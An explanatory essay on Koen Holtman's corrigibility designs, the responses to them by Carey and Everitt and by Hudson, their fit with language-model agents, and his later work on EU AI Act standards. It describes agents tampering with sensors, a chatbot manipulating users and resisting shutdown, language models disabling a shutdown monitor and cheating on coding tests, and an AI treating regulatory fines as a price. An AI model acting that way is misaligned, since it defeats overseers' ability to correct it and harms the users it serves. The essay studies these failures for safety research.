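The agent might also tamper with the sensor that counts its paperclips. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a ceiling on the reward for each step, and a penalty for entering an alarmed zone around the sensor. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of tampering undetected, and the penalty is 200 times the most it could gain. The expected penalty is then twice that maximum gain, so the agent does better by not tampering. But with a very large penalty, the agent might spend its resources on defending the zone, which could endanger bystanders.

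The cap does not solve the problem of sub-agents either. It accounts for the combined power of the agent and its creations, but if it takes effect after a sub-agent has started, it stops only the main agent.

### The 2022 dispute over real systems

Holtman defended these designs in a 2022 forum thread about a research contest on corrigibility, where he described the technical problem as mostly solved. Asked about the extra engineering cost of corrigibility in the 2015 sense, he said it was "low to non-existent" for the AI of the time, provided that developers avoided certain methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. He expected the cost to be low for AGI too, because he thought its builders would probably still use learned world models. He also said that most algorithms that learn a world model and plan with it already approximate his terminal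 agent.

He also revised his account of why the 2015 attempt by Soares and colleagues had failed. In 2019 he had partly blamed their "Platonic" model of the agent, in which nothing in the world can change how the agent makes decisions. He now thought the model had mattered little and that their mistake was using a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. They had asked what to expect *given* that nobody presses the button, when he thought they should have asked what would happen *if* the button had no effect.

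One participant doubted that the problem was solved. This participant argued that an AGI has to search for ways to reach a goal if it is to achieve things people cannot yet do, and that Holtman's methods might work only for agents too weak to do anything very impressive. Holtman agreed that such an AGI would need some kind of search. He answered that an agent can judge actions by their consequences and still be correctable, depending on the world in which it works out those consequences.

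A second participant thought Holtman might have solved a mathematical toy problem, which would be a considerable achievement, but called his broader claim misleading. This critic thought the hard part was knowing what kind of model a training process will produce. Holtman replied that until an AGI exists, optimism and pessimism are both speculation. His own optimism rested partly on the expectation that governments would ban dangerous designs, which does not answer the question about training.

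### Two later tests of the idea

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set a stricter standard. In their example, a chatbot that earns reward for keeping a person talking might manipulate the person into staying, or open a new window after being told to stop. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it always shuts down when told to, and ensures that people ask for a shutdown whenever stopping would be better, given the information they have. People must also be able to stop it at any time without suffering harm, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent has an expected value to people of at least zero.

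They then prove that utility indifference, the method behind the balancing term, meets a weaker version of this standard, but only under strong assumptions. One is that indifference alone keeps people well enough informed to ask for a shutdown when they should. Another is that the agent does nothing beforehand that would leave it unable to obey, such as building an unstoppable sub-agent. In a variant called causal indifference, the agent prepares for a shutdown order but disregards its own influence on whether the order comes. This variant can meet the full standard without the second assumption, but still needs the first. They find that none of the three earlier methods they examine reliably meets the full standard. Their own method does, but it requires knowledge of what people value. They admit that a designer with that knowledge could instead build an agent to pursue those values.

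Carey and Everitt cite Holtman's 2019 paper once, in a list of indifference methods. Their formula for utility indifference follows the 2015 report, so their results do not transfer directly to his version. Still, the point about information applies to his terminal agent, which has no reason to deceive people about whether to use the terminal, but also no reason to tell them when they should use it.

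*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the agent an option to refuse any update without penalty. The method scores each action by its value under the original goal, assuming the agent refuses updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only the score for its next action. Using effort or resources to block an update lowers the score, because the agent could refuse without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. Hudson proves that this makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance before an update arrives. An extension covers sub-agents, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible ones.

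*Corrigibility Transformation* appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In one experiment, a small neural network had to cross a grid and accept a shutdown signal that came 90% of the time. Networks trained with the paper's method accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the grid and 92% in another, compared with fewer than 10% for networks trained in four other ways.

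Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models used it 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. The models still cheated in 92% of cases, since the method changes how an agent responds to correction and leaves the rest of its goal unchanged.

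Hudson objects that the balancing term in Holtman's 2020 paper requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent or the shutdown signal. This is partly right, since Holtman's proofs place the agent's computer outside the modelled world, but they include the terminal signal in it, as *i*. The two methods are also more alike than the objection suggests, because both judge actions by a future in which the current goal continues. Hudson's agent might therefore also lobby to prevent people's reaction to a refusal that never happens. The grid experiments do not test this, because they contain no people who could react.

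### Language-model agents

Holtman's designs need a system that predicts the world in one part and chooses actions in another, so that designers can change the predictions without changing the goal. The world model can be almost unreadable, as long as designers can extract the sensor readings it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also allows for agents that learn which actions to take without a separate world model. Holtman thinks the interlocks are easy to add to these agents, but warns that training one to imitate a counterfactual planner could take impractically long.

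Today's language-model agents fit the designs poorly. A single trained network produces both the reasoning and the action, and its knowledge of the world is spread throughout, so there is no separate planning world in which a designer could reroute an arrow. Developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train these models, so Holtman's low 2022 estimate of the cost may not apply to them.

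Developers can edit the text that such an agent reads and writes. In an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added a sentence to a model's reasoning about a grid task, stating that its second-choice action was correct. The model switched to that action every time when its confidence in its first choice was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 95%. Written reasoning can therefore strongly influence what a model does, but the added sentence named the action to take, whereas Holtman's method changes the agent's predictions and lets it work out the action. The model also did not switch in over a third of the most confident cases, so this kind of edit could not support a proof like his.

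Engineers can still put a stop button and a time limit around a language-model agent, because both work from outside the agent. But they cannot remove the agent's knowledge of the button from its planning in the way Holtman's design requires. They also cannot easily apply his cap, because such an agent does not normally calculate an expected utility.

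## From design proposals to European AI standards

Holtman's designs can make AI safer only if developers use them. His last paper of 2021, *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021), is about how other people could require developers to do so. He addresses everyone in the debate about AI, not only AI researchers, and wants to tell them which demands they could usefully make of designers, meaning demands that existing technology can meet.

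Holtman would rather have representatives of everyone affected agree on what "aligned" AI means than define it himself, because the word expresses a moral judgment. Their agreement would be a kind of social contract, under which a developer that meets certain obligations may call its AI aligned. If nobody updated or enforced the contract, people would soon stop accepting it.

To help non-specialists in this debate, Holtman describes people, companies, governments and AI systems as each having a cognitive architecture, a set of connected parts for observing the world, processing those observations and acting. People have already added parts to companies and governments to keep them in line with human needs, and he suggests demanding similar parts in powerful AI systems.

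### A compliance officer made of software

One such part is the compliance officer, who blocks a company's illegal plans however profitable they are. Holtman's law-abiding reward maximiser uses software to do the same job. When choosing advertisements for a website, for example, the system first lists every advertisement it could show a visitor. Before estimating any profits, it uses a filter to remove the illegal ones, which may include gambling advertisements if the visitor is a minor. Another program then estimates the profit from each of the rest, and the system shows the most profitable one.

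For the filter, Holtman suggests an expert system, a type of AI that was most fashionable in the 1980s. It does not learn; programmers ask the company's lawyers which laws apply and write them out as rules that a computer can follow. Holtman says that companies routinely use such designs, but that machine-learning researchers are unlikely to propose one. They would rather start a research project to have a neural network translate the law into rules automatically. In 2021 nobody could make that work reliably in general, so action on a reasonable demand could be delayed until there was a breakthrough, even though existing methods could meet it.

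The filter suits a system that picks its actions from a list. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes text or code, because nobody can list all its possible actions or describe each one in terms that the rules cover.

### When a fine becomes a price

Holtman also considers an AI that deals with a company's customers through a website and learns to maximise profit. Customers who feel mistreated can complain to a regulator, which may fine the company. As the AI's world model improves, it learns which customers are likely to complain and provides correct but expensive service only to them, treating the expected fine as a cost of doing business.

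Suppose that correct treatment costs 30 per customer and a complaint always leads to a fine of 200. If a customer has a 40% chance of complaining, the expected fine is 80, so the AI treats that customer correctly. If the chance is 5%, the expected fine is only 10, and the AI saves 20 by mistreating the customer.

Holtman accepts that people may disagree about whether this is always wrong. But he expects that if every company and customer had such an AI, there would be a race to the bottom that could destabilise markets and society. In 2021, he thought this would take at least one more major technical breakthrough.

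One of his remedies is to remove the regulator from the AI's world model, an idea based partly on counterfactual planning. The AI then can't predict a fine, so it can't treat one as a price. A simpler version leaves the world model alone and excludes fines from the profit that the AI receives as its reward. Holtman also considers counting each fine 100 times, or adding a penalty for the mistreatment itself. In the example, the AI treats a customer correctly if it expects mistreatment to cost more than 30:

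| Chance of a complaint | Ordinary fine | Regulator removed | Fine counted 100 times | Penalty of 50 for any mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 0 | 8,000 | 50 |
| 5% | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

Removing the regulator stops the AI from favouring customers who complain, as Holtman claims. In this example, however, it also leaves the AI with no reason to treat anyone correctly, so the company would need to add a legal filter or a direct penalty. Counting each fine 100 times still does not protect a customer who almost never complains. Holtman considers the direct penalty safer, but people would first have to agree on how to measure mistreatment.

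He conceded that editing a neural network's world model in this way was an open research problem. Programmers who build a world model by hand can leave the regulator out, but nobody had software that could reliably remove it from a trained network. Counterfactual planning avoids the problem because it leaves the learned model unedited.

The problem still appears to be unsolved for large neural networks in late 2026. Researchers can change individual facts in a language model, but a regulator is connected to so many other facts, such as those about complaint forms and court cases, that a capable model could probably infer that it exists.

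### Who should write the specification

Much of Holtman's argument concerns how information technology divides work between two teams. A specification team works out what a system should do, which involves dealing with people whose interests conflict, and an implementation team then makes the system do it. Machine-learning researchers usually treat the reward function as the whole specification and build systems that can maximise any reward function they receive. Holtman thinks this approach offers them a career free of politics, with clear benchmarks of success.

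In Holtman's experience, the vast majority of technical experts ignore or deflect gentle attempts to recruit them to the specification team. He suspects that many like the idea of an AI that learns its reward function from a human teacher because they hope it will spare them the difficult conversations. He thinks pushing them harder would be unkind and probably useless. Instead, he would treat many alignment problems as problems of politics and systems engineering, and stop expecting machine-learning researchers to lead on all of them.

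His evidence about researchers' motives is personal, and he acknowledges that many of them are keen to work on safety problems within their field. But his argument about the division of labour doesn't depend on their motives, because even a perfect method for maximising a reward function doesn't settle what the function should reward or who should decide.

### How a standard comes to support the AI Act

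Standards committees do specification work of this kind, and Holtman joined one less than a year after he presented the paper. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, and harmonised standards translate them into technical detail. The process has five steps, which the European Commission and Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe:

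1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards that cover particular legal requirements. Its request for the AI Act lists ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft. They join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but do not write the text.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, where national bodies and other interested parties can comment on it.
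4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if it is satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation gives the standard its legal effect, called the presumption of conformity. If a provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) follows the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

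The draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, went to public enquiry in May 2026. It requires a provider to work out what its system is for, how people might misuse it and what harm could follow. The provider must then estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks that are too high, and keep watching for new ones after the system is on the market. Harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights even if the person never notices, as can happen with covert surveillance.

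The draft does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so each provider has to set its own objective criteria. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a standard for every kind of AI can hardly set a common limit, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose additional standards for each sector, with their own thresholds. Testing is also difficult because a model may give different outputs for the same input. They would therefore require its measured properties, rather than its exact outputs, to remain stable when testers repeat a test.

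### Delay and a shortcut

JTC 21 fell behind schedule. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October 2025 the technical boards of the two standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard if its public enquiry has a positive result.

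The second measure reduces the influence of public comments. If the bodies skip the vote, they will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Someone who objects in 2026 that prEN 18228 sets no limit on risk might therefore see no change in the first edition.

The Commission said it would assess every requested draft before the enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's work on inclusiveness. An early check could prevent the Commission from rejecting a finished standard.

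The EU has also postponed the obligations. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that standalone high-risk systems in eight categories now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Other high-risk systems have a separate deadline in August 2028. prEN 18228 is listed for publication on 30 March 2027, which would miss the late 2026 target but leave the Commission eight months to review and cite it before the first deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the amendments only provided more time and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

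### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work and that the public can't find out who the experts work for. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It argued from two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so they should be written as openly as other EU law. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

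In its reply, the European Commission said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that releasing preparatory documents before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it had no record of the experts' affiliations. On the committee's make-up, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It added that the work needs industry expertise because companies are the main users of standards.

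The questionnaire is evidence that industry experts do not form a simple majority, but outsiders cannot check the result without knowing who the experts work for. Headcount also does not measure influence, because a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting, while the Commission acknowledges that the long and costly process makes it hard for civil society groups to take part.

### Holtman's part in the work

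Soon after he joined JTC 21, Holtman began looking for ways to bring more people into its work. In March 2023 he led a pilot project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers do research in teams. The pilot grew into the AI Standards Lab, which turns research on AI safety into text that standards committees can use. On 22 December 2023 Holtman advertised for two or three full-time research analysts to write contributions for JTC 21. They would produce checklists of risk sources, possible harms and ways to manage them, with a focus on the most advanced AI systems.

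In May 2024 JTC 21 planned to add an annex, provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue", to its risk management standard. The annex would have the same three kinds of entry as the Lab's checklists. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), Holtman also wrote a style guide explaining to committee newcomers how to write contributions to the annex. Members could share the guide freely with outside experts, who could then draft text together and submit it through a member.

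The Lab published its own catalogue in October 2024. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a broad range of tasks. Holtman is one of its six authors, with both the Lab and Holtman Systems Research listed as his affiliations. The entries range from training data to cybersecurity, and include deception by AI agents and agents that spread copies of themselves. Each entry describes a risk or a measure without specifying when anyone should use it, because the authors wanted to leave that decision to regulators and standards writers. They placed the catalogue in the public domain so that committees could paste its text into a standard.

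Two things limit how much of the catalogue JTC 21 could use. The committee's current standards focus on high-risk systems, while a separate code of practice helps providers meet the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission's request also defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include research at an experimental stage. The catalogue therefore labels some of its measures "experimental". Holtman's own designs for correctable agents, which he tested in small simulated worlds, would probably count as experimental too.

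The public record of his standards work ends there. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 has an annex with examples of hazards and harms, which may have grown out of the planned Risk Catalogue. No known public source shows who wrote the annex or whether it contains text from Holtman or the Lab. ETUC's newsletter puts "NL" after his name, which suggests that he joined through the Dutch standards body. It is not publicly known whether he has held an office in JTC 21 or a role in the Dutch committee that follows its work.

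The committee's rules make such gaps likely. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Even their internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert.

### What happens when experts disagree

Holtman has argued in an online forum that standards can work for AI even though experts disagree about how to prove that a powerful system is safe. In his view, a committee can always decide not to agree. If its members can't settle on a method for showing that a type of system is safe enough, the standard will contain no way for that system to comply. If the law made compliance with the standard compulsory, the developer could never sell the system in the EU or let EU residents use it over the Internet. He expects the most unpredictable systems to be the easiest cases,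 because experts would quickly agree that no available test could show them to be safe.

He added that the AI Act offers developers other legal routes to the market, so failing to meet a standard doesn't amount to a ban. But he said these routes would still involve some expert scrutiny.

The most serious objection is that a standards committee may be the wrong body to make such decisions. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argues that EU policymakers appear to rely on standards for detailed guidance on protecting fundamental rights, while the bodies that write them seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. This objection is especially difficult for Holtman because his 2021 paper calls for an agreement among representatives of everyone affected. A committee of technical experts that works largely in private falls well short of that, even if its members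 include consumer groups and trade unions.

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, also weakens his argument about disagreement. A committee can exclude an unpredictable system by default only if the standard sets a level of safety the system must reach, but under this draft the provider writes the criteria. The draft limits the provider's choice by defining acceptable risk by "the current values of society". It still leaves much of this moral judgment to the company, although Holtman and his co-authors wrote in the 2024 catalogue that a company's engineers and managers should not make it alone.
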